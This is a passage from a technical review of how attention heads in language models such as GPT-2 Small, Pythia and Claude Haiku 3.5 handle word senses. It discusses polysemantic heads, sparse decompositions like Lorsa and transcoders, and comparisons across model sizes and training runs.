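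Minegishi and colleagues conclude from layer 4 that attention contributes more to separating senses than the other components do, whereas Ait Hou and Hwa find that word form dominates attention outputs in early layers about as much as it dominates MLP neurons. The studies use different sentences and read activations in different places, and one measures SAE features while the other measures the outputs directly. But the case that attention outputs separate senses better is weak because it rests on specificity, which random changes can raise.

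Neither result shows whether individual heads differ. Ait Hou and Hwa placed the outputs of all the heads side by side in one long vector, so the similarity of two uses with head outputs $u_h$ and $v_h$ is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_h u_h\cdot v_h}{\sqrt{\sum_h\lVert u_h\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h\lVert v_h\rVert^2}}$$

The single "bank" head described earlier writes (0.8, 0) after "loan" and (0, 0.8) after "river", so the cosine between its two outputs is 0. If heads A and B each handle one sense, their joined output is (0.8, 0, 0, 0) after "loan" and (0, 0, 0, 0.8) after "river", and the cosine is also 0. The ratio would therefore be the same whether one head handled both senses or each sense had its own head.

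A researcher could calculate the ratio for each head from the same sentences and activations, but would also have to compare the lengths of each head's outputs for the two senses. The outputs of a head dedicated to one sense may differ mainly in length. Head A's output after "river" is (0, 0), which has no direction, so its cosine with any other vector is undefined. In a real model, the output would be close to zero instead, and its direction could be mostly noise.

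## What single heads do across ordinary text

Researchers often identify a head's function with a narrow test, such as a few hundred short sentences that each contain an ambiguous noun. On ordinary text the head may also do something else, or the test may have captured one case of a broader function. For example, *Copy Suppression* examined head 10.7, one of the name-suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small, across the full range of the model's training text. The head lowers the score of any word, not just a name, that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared. This role accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect, so its behaviour in the name task with Mary and John was a side effect of suppressing repeated words in general.

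The heads that Rivière and Trott found in Pythia could also behave unexpectedly on ordinary text. Head (1,14), for example, might be active mainly in lists, dates or computer code.

### A review of every head in GPT-2 Small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, reviewed all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They trained an SAE for each layer on the outputs of its heads, placed side by side before the output matrix combines them. Each SAE feature is therefore a long vector with one slice per head, and the length of a slice roughly indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. The share of feature *i* that belongs to head *k* is

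$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the slice for head *k*. If a layer had three heads with slices of length 3, 0.5 and 0.5, their shares would be 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%.

For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest shares and read passages that activated them. A head counted as a candidate for having a single role only if all ten features were closely related. Fourteen heads passed, which is the basis for the estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

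Deciding which features were unrelated took judgement. All ten features of head 5.10 tracked the context of a passage, but the head was counted as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated. Another reader might have called tracking context one general role. Head 8.1 was not counted as polysemantic because all ten of its features involved copying a preposition, although "with" and "from" mean quite different things.

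The rule was also strict, since one odd feature disqualified a head and about a fifth of the SAE features had no clear interpretation. But only eight more heads had just one or two odd features, so including them would lower the estimate only to about 85%. The estimate could also be too low, because ten features are a small sample and a head that passed may have other roles. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat a head's related features as only weak evidence that it has a single role.

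The researchers confirmed one polysemantic head, 10.2, without using the SAEs. It helps to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to complete web links. They removed each head in layer 10 in turn, and performance on both tasks fell most when they removed 10.2.

They also compared two heads in layer 5 that seemed to do the same thing. Both are induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. After "Harry Potter … Harry", for example, an induction head attends to "Potter" and raises its probability. Head 5.1 needed at least two matching tokens, while one was usually enough for head 5.5. When the researchers altered real text so that only one token matched, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. The heads therefore differ in how much context has to match, regardless of the words. The cue-attending heads in Pythia-410M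 might differ in a similar way, which would make them look more redundant on short test sentences than they are.

A researcher could use the attribution formula to look for heads dedicated to one sense of a word. They would find the features that are active for lamb as meat but not as an animal, and vice versa, then calculate each head's share. The features for both senses would belong to the same head in the case of the single "bank" head described earlier, but to different heads in the case of heads A and B. Kissane and colleagues have released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small, so the researcher would not need to train new ones. In their own review, Kissane and colleagues found features for topics such as cars, solar power and Apple's technology, but they did not test ambiguous words.

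### A head with three behaviours

Anthropic's HeadVis tool shows where a head attends most strongly across a large collection of text. Luger and colleagues used it on an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that previous work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. They found three behaviours, which together account for most of the examples they saw.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
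| Years | The model splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1" |
| Split words | The model splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret" |
| Newlines | The head attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model work out the line's width |

Luger and colleagues tested whether the head treats tokens differently when they look different to a person. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that vectors with many dimensions can be plotted in two or three. They took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and plotted the queries, keys and outputs separately. In all three plots, the three behaviours formed distinct clusters.

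Luger and colleagues use PCA only to suggest hypotheses. Clusters can differ in ways that don't affect attention, and behaviours that overlap in a plot may be separable in dimensions the plot leaves out. The number of behaviours also depends on how one describes them. Attention within years and attention within split words could count as two behaviours, or as one that links the pieces of something the model has split up. A behaviour that seems well understood can also have unexpected limits. The researchers tried one year after another in the same sentence and found that the head attends strongly within years only from 1000 to 1986.

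In the same analysis of an ambiguous word, clusters in a head's outputs alone would not show that the head had two functions, because the single "bank" head would also produce clusters. The head's queries would be more informative, except in the first layer, where the word's vector does not yet contain any context.

Heads like this also complicate ablation, because removing this one would affect years, long words and line breaks together. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out, an ablation can show that a head is important without showing which of its functions mattered.

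### One operation on many contents

Earlier work had found that another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 picks the right answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most in HeadVis were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

To see what the examples had in common, Luger and colleagues broke the head's attention scores down into pairs of features, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to. In a multiple-choice question, a feature for "about to answer" matched a feature for "correct answer". In other text, the head matched different features in a similar way, such as those for classifying a review's sentiment or tracking two speakers in a dialogue. In each case, it attended to content the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

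The features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the answer-selection head's key matrix maps them close together. By contrast, when the researchers repeated the analysis for the line-width head's behaviour on years, the closest features were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single general function. They are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a few examples and have no description of the function precise enough to test on every passage.

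A third head attends to things that don't belong. In one test, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. If its attention had nothing to do with geography, that would happen about 20% of the time.

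The head's QK circuit shows how this works. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine of +0.17 after subtracting what all countries or all cities have in common. After the head turns them into queries and keys, the average cosine is −0.47 for a country's own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. The same pair of matrices does this for every country tested, so the model doesn't need a separate head for each country.

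The researchers call this same-set suppression. It explains only part of what the head does on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

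Head (3,2) in Pythia-14M may have fetched the cue in the same indirect way when it attended to "of" in "friendly sort of lamb".

The answer-selection head, the same-set head, the induction heads and the preposition head in GPT-2 Small each apply one operation to many kinds of content. The general-purpose translation heads that Mąka and colleagues found are similar. If heads for ambiguous words follow this pattern, we should expect a head that fetches whatever narrows down the meaning of nouns like "lamb", "bank" and "bat", rather than a head that handles only meat-related meanings.

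But some heads do specialise in particular content. In GPT-2 Small, six of the top features of head 0.1 were variants of the word "of", and head 10.6 dealt with official titles. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) masked the heads of a multilingual model and sorted them into English-specific, Hindi-specific, language-agnostic and miscellaneous groups. A head that specialised in food-related word senses would be no more surprising than one that specialised in Hindi. The case studies from Claude Haiku 3.5 also cover only a few heads, which the researchers chose partly because earlier work had studied them or because they had extreme scores on some measure. A larger sample is now available in the HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, which Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

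### Replacing heads with smaller units

If most heads have several roles and some roles involve several heads, a single head may be the wrong unit to examine. Two methods from 2025 replace a layer's heads with thousands of simpler units.

He and colleagues call their method Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. In each layer of Pythia-160M, it replaces 12 heads with about 6,000 units and trains them to reproduce the layer's output. Each unit has an attention pattern, like a head, but can read from only one direction and write to only one. At position *i*, the strength of unit *u* is

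$$z_i^{u}=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{u}\,(x_j\cdot w_V^{u})$$

and the unit adds $z_i^{u}w_O^{u}$ to the stream. Only the 64 strongest units at each position are allowed to contribute. A unit might, for example, read a "cooking" direction at "marinated" and write a "food" direction at "lamb".

There are fewer independent attention patterns than units because each group of 64 units shares a QK circuit, which leaves 96 different circuits per layer. He et al. tried giving the units simpler QK circuits, but the results became much worse when the circuits had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads.

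Many of the units described are narrow versions of known heads. One performs induction only for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two of the original heads. Others perform induction for last names, abbreviations or Italian text. The units were about as easy to interpret as SAE features, judging by how well GPT-4o could predict their activity from a short description.

The number of units that combine several heads depends on the definition used. The earlier figures, in which about half of the units draw mainly on one head, count the heads needed to supply 90% of a unit's output. The paper's main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, which matches those figures only if "several" means three or more.

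The clearest example of units working together comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Given the prompt "36+62=", three units fetch information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, although no unit is dedicated to it. A model could identify word senses in the same way, with one unit for food, another for animals and a third for things people buy. A combination of active units would then represent the meat sense of "lamb".

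Multitoken transcoders, which Jermyn and colleagues describe as preliminary work, keep the original heads' attention patterns and mix them. Each feature first gets an activation at every position, much as in an SAE. The method then moves these activations between positions, using a weighted combination of the heads' patterns:

$$m_i^{f}=\sum_{j\le i}\Big(\sum_h \ell_h^{f}\,a_{ij}^{h}\Big)s_j^{f}$$

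Here $s_j^f$ is the activation of feature *f* at position *j*, $m_i^f$ is the amount that arrives at position *i*, and the head weights $\ell_h^f$ are how much the feature relies on each head. Suppose a cooking feature has an activation of 1 at "marinated" and relies on two heads, each with a head weight of 0.5. If those heads attend from "lamb" to "marinated" with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.4, an activation of 0.6 arrives at "lamb".

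Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that the text is about to reverse. When the researchers grouped features by the heads each feature relied on, some groups had a recognisable theme, such as induction, predicting punctuation or locating a word within its clause.

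Features in the same group have nearly the same attention pattern, so they must differ in the information they move. This is further evidence that one attention pattern can move many kinds of information. The groups varied smoothly in size and did not fall into distinct types, such as small ones that move one kind of information and large ones that copy almost anything.

### Splitting one behaviour into many

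Neither study tested ambiguous words or reports a unit that tracks a word sense. The closest is a Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M labelled "Apple Inc. and products (iPhone etc.)". It might help the model distinguish the company from the fruit, but the mention of iPhones suggests that it tracks the topic of the text. He and colleagues found other units that clearly track topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, some attend from every later word in a passage to keywords about the presidency, alcohol addiction or terms of service.

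Even a unit that responded only to lamb as meat would be weak evidence for a sense-dedicated head. Luger and colleagues object that methods like these give every unit a single output direction, while some behaviours need many. A head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" performs one operation, but its outputs point in different directions, so these methods would represent it with many units. Lorsa could likewise split a head that copies information from any cue to any noun into units for food, animals and money, and this division would be an artifact of the method.

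If the food and animal units came from the same head and attended from nouns to their cues in the same way, they would probably be parts of one general behaviour. The case for calling them separate would be better if they came from different heads, or if one attended to "marinated" but not "friendly" while the other did the reverse.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) studies an image model and gives every head its own encoder, so each feature's activation depends on only one head. The same design would show directly which heads carry a distinction between word senses. But no encoder would detect a sense that can be read only from the sum of two heads, as in the earlier example with *s* + *t* and *s* − *t*.

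### Taking the weights apart

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide up a model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They train the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any input, and its output should stay nearly the same when an adversary removes any combination of the rest. They apply the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

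An attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. Because the matrices cover all the heads in a layer, a piece can belong to several heads, and most do. In the layer studied most closely, one head gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others also attended to it considerably. Removing a single query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads.

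Previous-token heads that look separate can therefore be parts of one function that spans the layer. They seem to read mostly different information from the tokens they attend to, so they are not simply copies of one another. If the same is true in Pythia-14M, removing head (3,2) alone would remove only part of the function that finds cues directly before a noun.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) finds that, within individual Pythia heads involved in the name task, a few directions generally account for more of the attention at the end of training than at the start. Applied to "lamb", this kind of analysis could show whether a head uses the same directions to attend to "marinated" and to "friendly".

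Bushnaq and colleagues also found a case that resembles a word-sense test. "It" refers to something in "It is mine", but is only a dummy subject in "It is unusual". One key piece responds to "it" and pairs with a query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it", mostly through a single head. The pair does this for both uses, although the key piece tends to matter more for the dummy one. The pair sometimes also makes the model attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

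The pair therefore depends mainly on the word's form, as many neurons in GPT-2 Small do. But the model had little information to separate the two uses, because "mine" and "unusual" come after the verb. A fairer test would put the word that shows the meaning first, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and check whether the same pieces are active for both.

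## Comparing models of different sizes and training runs

To test whether heads specialise more as models grow, researchers need models that differ as little as possible except in size. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a family of models built for such comparisons, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All of the standard models were trained on the same English text in the same order. The developers later added the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, because interpretability researchers had asked for it, according to EleutherAI's page for the model, *Pythia-14M-deduped*.

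### Disambiguation from 14 million to 12 billion parameters

Rivière and Trott calculated R² at the end of training for models across the whole Pythia family. They report that Pythia-410M reached 92% of the R² of Pythia-12B, the largest model, which implies an R² of about 0.57 for Pythia-12B.

| Model | R² in its best layer |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.15 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.524 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.598 |
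| Pythia-12B | about 0.57 |
| Agreement between human raters | 0.64 |

On average, R² rose by 0.16 for each tenfold increase in parameters, but most of the gain came among the smaller models. It rose by about 0.26 per tenfold increase between 14M and 410M, and by about 0.06 between 410M and 6.9B. R² fell slightly from 6.9B to 12B, but this may be chance, since the test covers 84 nouns and the comparison uses one training run of each size.

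The test may account for part of the slowdown, because human raters agree with one another only partly, and a model near 0.64 has little left to gain. Still, 0.64 is not a strict limit, since Trott and Bergen's sense labels alone reached 0.66 on their full set of words.

Trott and Rivière also found better disambiguation in larger models of the BERT family. After accounting for size and layer depth, multilingual models had an R² about 0.16 lower than monolingual ones. A multilingual model has to fit several languages into the same number of parameters. In Spanish, the heads that attended most to the cue also gave it less weight in multilingual models than in monolingual ones, but there was no such difference in English.

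None of this shows whether larger models use different heads for different senses. A larger model could separate the senses of "lamb" better because it has a head for each sense, or because one head retrieves cues from the context more reliably and the MLPs use them better.

### Attention maps for nine models

Rivière and Trott also mapped how strongly every head in nine fully trained Pythia models attends from the ambiguous noun to its cue. This attention varied widely among heads in the same model. The maps show it as *z*-scores. In Pythia-14M, for example, attention from head (3,2) is about 3.7 standard deviations above the model's average.

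These scores are good for finding unusual heads within one model but poor for comparing models, because the highest possible *z*-score depends on the number of heads, *n*:

$$z_{\max}=\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose one head in each model gives the cue a weight of 0.76 and every other head gives it 0.05. That head's *z*-score would be 4.7 in Pythia-14M (24 heads), 19.5 in Pythia-410M (384 heads) and 37.9 in Pythia-12B (1,440 heads). It would look eight times as specialised in the largest model as in the smallest, even though it gives the cue the same weight in both. Comparing raw attention weights would avoid this problem.

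Previous-token heads will also stand out on the maps because the cue comes directly before the noun. Trott found that, among Pythia models up to 410M parameters, these heads form slightly earlier and reach higher peak weights in larger models. A stronger head on a larger model's map may therefore just be a better previous-token head.

Moving the cue or changing its part of speech would help rule this out, but Rivière and Trott ran those tests only on the 14M and 410M models. They also ran no ablations on models larger than 410M. For larger Pythia models, their only evidence about heads is attention weights measured on one type of sentence at the end of training.

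### Nine more runs of Pythia-14M

Training starts from random weights, so two models with the same design can end up organised differently. To study this, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained each of five Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, nine more times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in training.

Rivière and Trott repeated the first part of their analysis on the nine new runs of Pythia-14M. R² rose sharply at about the same point in every run, although the final scores varied. The largest changes in attention to the cue again came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

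The finding about head (3,2) therefore applies to one trained copy of Pythia-14M. A researcher who tested every head in layer 3 would miss the head with the strongest attention in about half the runs. A claim about the design in general would have to be looser, for example that a 14M model usually develops a middle-layer head that attends strongly from these nouns to their cues.

The runs differ in their initial weights and in how van der Wal and colleagues shuffled and packed documents into training batches, so either difference could determine where the head forms. Rivière and Trott, however, describe the runs as differing only in their initial weights.

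Trott found that previous-token heads in Pythia-14M also tend to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the run. If the two kinds of head always formed in the same layer within a run, they would probably be the same heads. That would fit the results for head (3,2), which attended mainly to "of" when the researchers moved the cue.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between the 14M and 410M models comes from size. The original Pythia-14M had no head that passed all three of Rivière and Trott's tests, while Pythia-410M had one, (1,14). Rivière and Trott did not repeat those tests on the additional runs. There are ten runs of each size, so a researcher could count how many contain a head as general as (1,14). If most of the 410M runs had one and none of the 14M runs did, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

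Two of the 410M runs would need separate treatment because their training loss spiked and their performance suddenly dropped. This did not happen in any of the other runs that van der Wal and colleagues examined.

### What carries over between models

Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond. The table applies them to heads that attend to cues.

| Correspondence | Question | Evidence from 14M and 410M |
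|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do both models have heads that do this? | Yes for the original sentences, but only 410M had a head that passed all the tests |
| Developmental | Do the heads form at a similar point in training? | Yes, mostly around steps 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Positional | Are they in similar places? | Layer 3 or 4 of 6 in 14M, and mostly layers 1 to 4 of 24 in 410M |
| Relational | Do they interact with similar components? | Not tested |
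| Configurational | Do their weights have a similar geometry? | Not tested |

Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary, so two models could support the same general claim even if one had a head for the meat sense of "lamb" in layer 3 and the other had one in layer 5. But each model would need such a head, and nobody has shown that any model has one.

The best evidence that functions carry over comes from other tasks. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied circuits, the sets of heads and MLPs that a model uses for a task. They tested four tasks, including the choice between Mary and John, in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. For each task and model, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted the connections outside it.

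Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head (4,6) began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, head (5,9) stopped predicting the next item in sequences such as days of the week, just as head (11,0) became better at it. Rivière and Trott's "passing the baton" in Pythia-14M may be another example.

The method for solving the name task stayed much the same despite these changes. Tigges and colleagues first worked out its steps in Pythia-160M, then measured how much each step contributed at later checkpoints and in models up to 2.8B. The heads responsible for a step generally accounted for more than half of the relevant effect. There were some differences. For example, heads that detect repeated words had a role in the larger models but not in Pythia-160M.

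Larger models also tended to use larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in a circuit ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the four tasks. This is only modest evidence that larger models spread functions over more heads. With at most six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the four does. Pythia-2.8B also has about 20 times as many heads and MLPs as Pythia-70M, so its circuit could contain more components and still be a smaller share of the model.

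These results are harder to apply to word senses. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn, and nearly all their models eventually performed about equally well. But on disambiguation, Pythia-410M has more than three times the R² of Pythia-14M. The smaller model may use a cruder method, such as combining each noun with the word before it, rather than a smaller version of the larger model's method.

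Models that perform similarly can still behave differently in detail. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that different training runs of the same model gave to multiple-choice questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was only about 0.5, although accuracy was generally consistent across runs.

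They also trained probes for seven linguistic tasks, including the meanings of words in context. The probes' scores followed nearly the same course in models of every size, with an average correlation of 0.99. But each probe used a weighted mixture of all the layers, with weights learned for each model, so it could succeed equally well wherever the information was. The similar scores therefore don't show that the same layers or heads carry a meaning in every model.

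### Depth, width and the number of heads

Even with many runs of each size, comparing Pythia-14M with Pythia-410M would not show which aspect of size matters. The table gives the model designs listed by Biderman and colleagues and by EleutherAI. The number of dimensions per head is the number of residual stream dimensions divided by the number of heads in a layer.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Stream dimensions | Dimensions per head |
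|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 4 | 24 | 128 | 32 |
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 512 | 64 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 | 256 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 2,048 | 128 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 2,560 | 80 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 5,120 | 128 |

Pythia-410M has four times as many layers as Pythia-14M and four times as many heads per layer. Its residual stream is eight times as wide, and each head works in twice as many dimensions. It has about 29 times as many parameters in total, but most of Pythia-14M's parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Excluding those tables, Pythia-410M has 254 times as many parameters as Pythia-14M.

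These changes could affect specialisation in opposite ways. More heads give a model more chances to put the meat and animal senses of "lamb" in different heads. But one head with more dimensions can write in more independent directions, so it has more room to handle both senses. Extra layers could help heads specialise by sense, because later heads can respond to a sense that earlier layers have identified. But they could also make specialised heads less necessary by giving MLPs more chances to separate the senses.

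The larger model also learns more from the same training data. Pythia-14M was close to its final R² by step 2,000, while larger models kept improving well after that. Van der Wal and colleagues found that small models got worse at some tasks later in training. Comparing finished models therefore mixes the effects of design with the effects of how much each model has learned.

To separate the effect of model size from that of overall progress in disambiguation, one could compare an early checkpoint of Pythia-410M, with an R² near 0.15, to the finished Pythia-14M. If the larger model's heads already attended to cues regardless of their position or part of speech at that checkpoint, greater overall progress could not be the reason.

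Other differences probably matter less. Biderman and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for the 410M model and 0.001 for the smallest models. The training text may also differ. According to EleutherAI's page, its only 14M model was trained on text with duplicates removed, whereas van der Wal and colleagues used the standard text for their additional runs. Biderman and colleagues found that removing duplicates did not clearly improve performance.

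Some pairs of Pythia models would make cleaner comparisons:

- The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads, so a difference between them would point to the wider stream, the larger heads or the learning rate.
- The 2.8B and 6.9B models also match in layers and heads, which would provide a second test of the same thing at a larger scale.
- The 1B model has more than twice as many parameters as the 410M model but only a third as many heads. If specialisation depends mainly on the number of heads, it should be weaker in the 1B model.

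No two Pythia models differ only in their number of layers. The closest pair is 1B and 1.4B, which have residual streams of the same width, but the deeper 1.4B model also has twice as many heads per layer, each half as large. The claim that deeper models separate word senses more sharply is therefore untested, and it cannot be tested with the existing Pythia models. Researchers would have to train models that differ only in depth, with several runs of each, and measure each head's effect on each sense.

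### Heads in models above one billion parameters

Apart from Rivière and Trott's attention maps, there appears to be no study of how individual heads handle word senses in models with more than a billion parameters. The most closely related work is on other kinds of ambiguity. For example, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) examines how attention heads encode gender in translation.

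Mąka and colleagues found their general-purpose translation heads in all four models they tested, which have about 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some of these heads helped with several types of ambiguity and with translation from English into several languages. This is some evidence that general heads still exist at 9 billion parameters, but we can't tell from it whether they become more or less common with size, because the researchers tested fewer kinds of attention in the 9B model.

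The same study suggests that attention maps can overstate how widely a head is useful. In EuroLLM 1.7B, many of the same heads attended strongly to gender cues across target languages. The heads that improved accuracy when the researchers increased their attention to those cues overlapped much less across languages.

Increasing a head's attention to the relevant word can also reveal that the head is useful when ablation doesn't, because other heads can compensate for a removed one. Mąka and colleagues trained one head in EuroLLM 1.7B to attend more to the relevant word. The model's accuracy on German pronouns rose by 2.72 percentage points, from 83.14%, while general translation quality barely changed.

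Testing every head this way would take too much computation in a large model, so they used gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for the right translation would change if each head attended slightly more to the cue. They then intervened mainly on the most promising 3% of pairs of head and attention type, which cut computation by more than 96%.

A researcher could use the same method for "lamb", testing sentences about the meat and sentences about the animal separately. When a head attends more to the cue, accuracy should improve on both senses if the head is shared, but on only one if it is dedicated to that sense. The sentences would have to be hard enough for the model to make mistakes, so that accuracy can improve.

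Results for gender may not predict the results for senses. German has three genders, so a model could easily devote a few heads to them, but the language has far more word senses than a model has heads. Studies of senses in larger models have not measured heads separately. Scott and colleagues tested whole layers in a model with 32 billion parameters, and Ait Hou and Hwa studied models with up to 70 billion parameters but combined all the heads in each layer.
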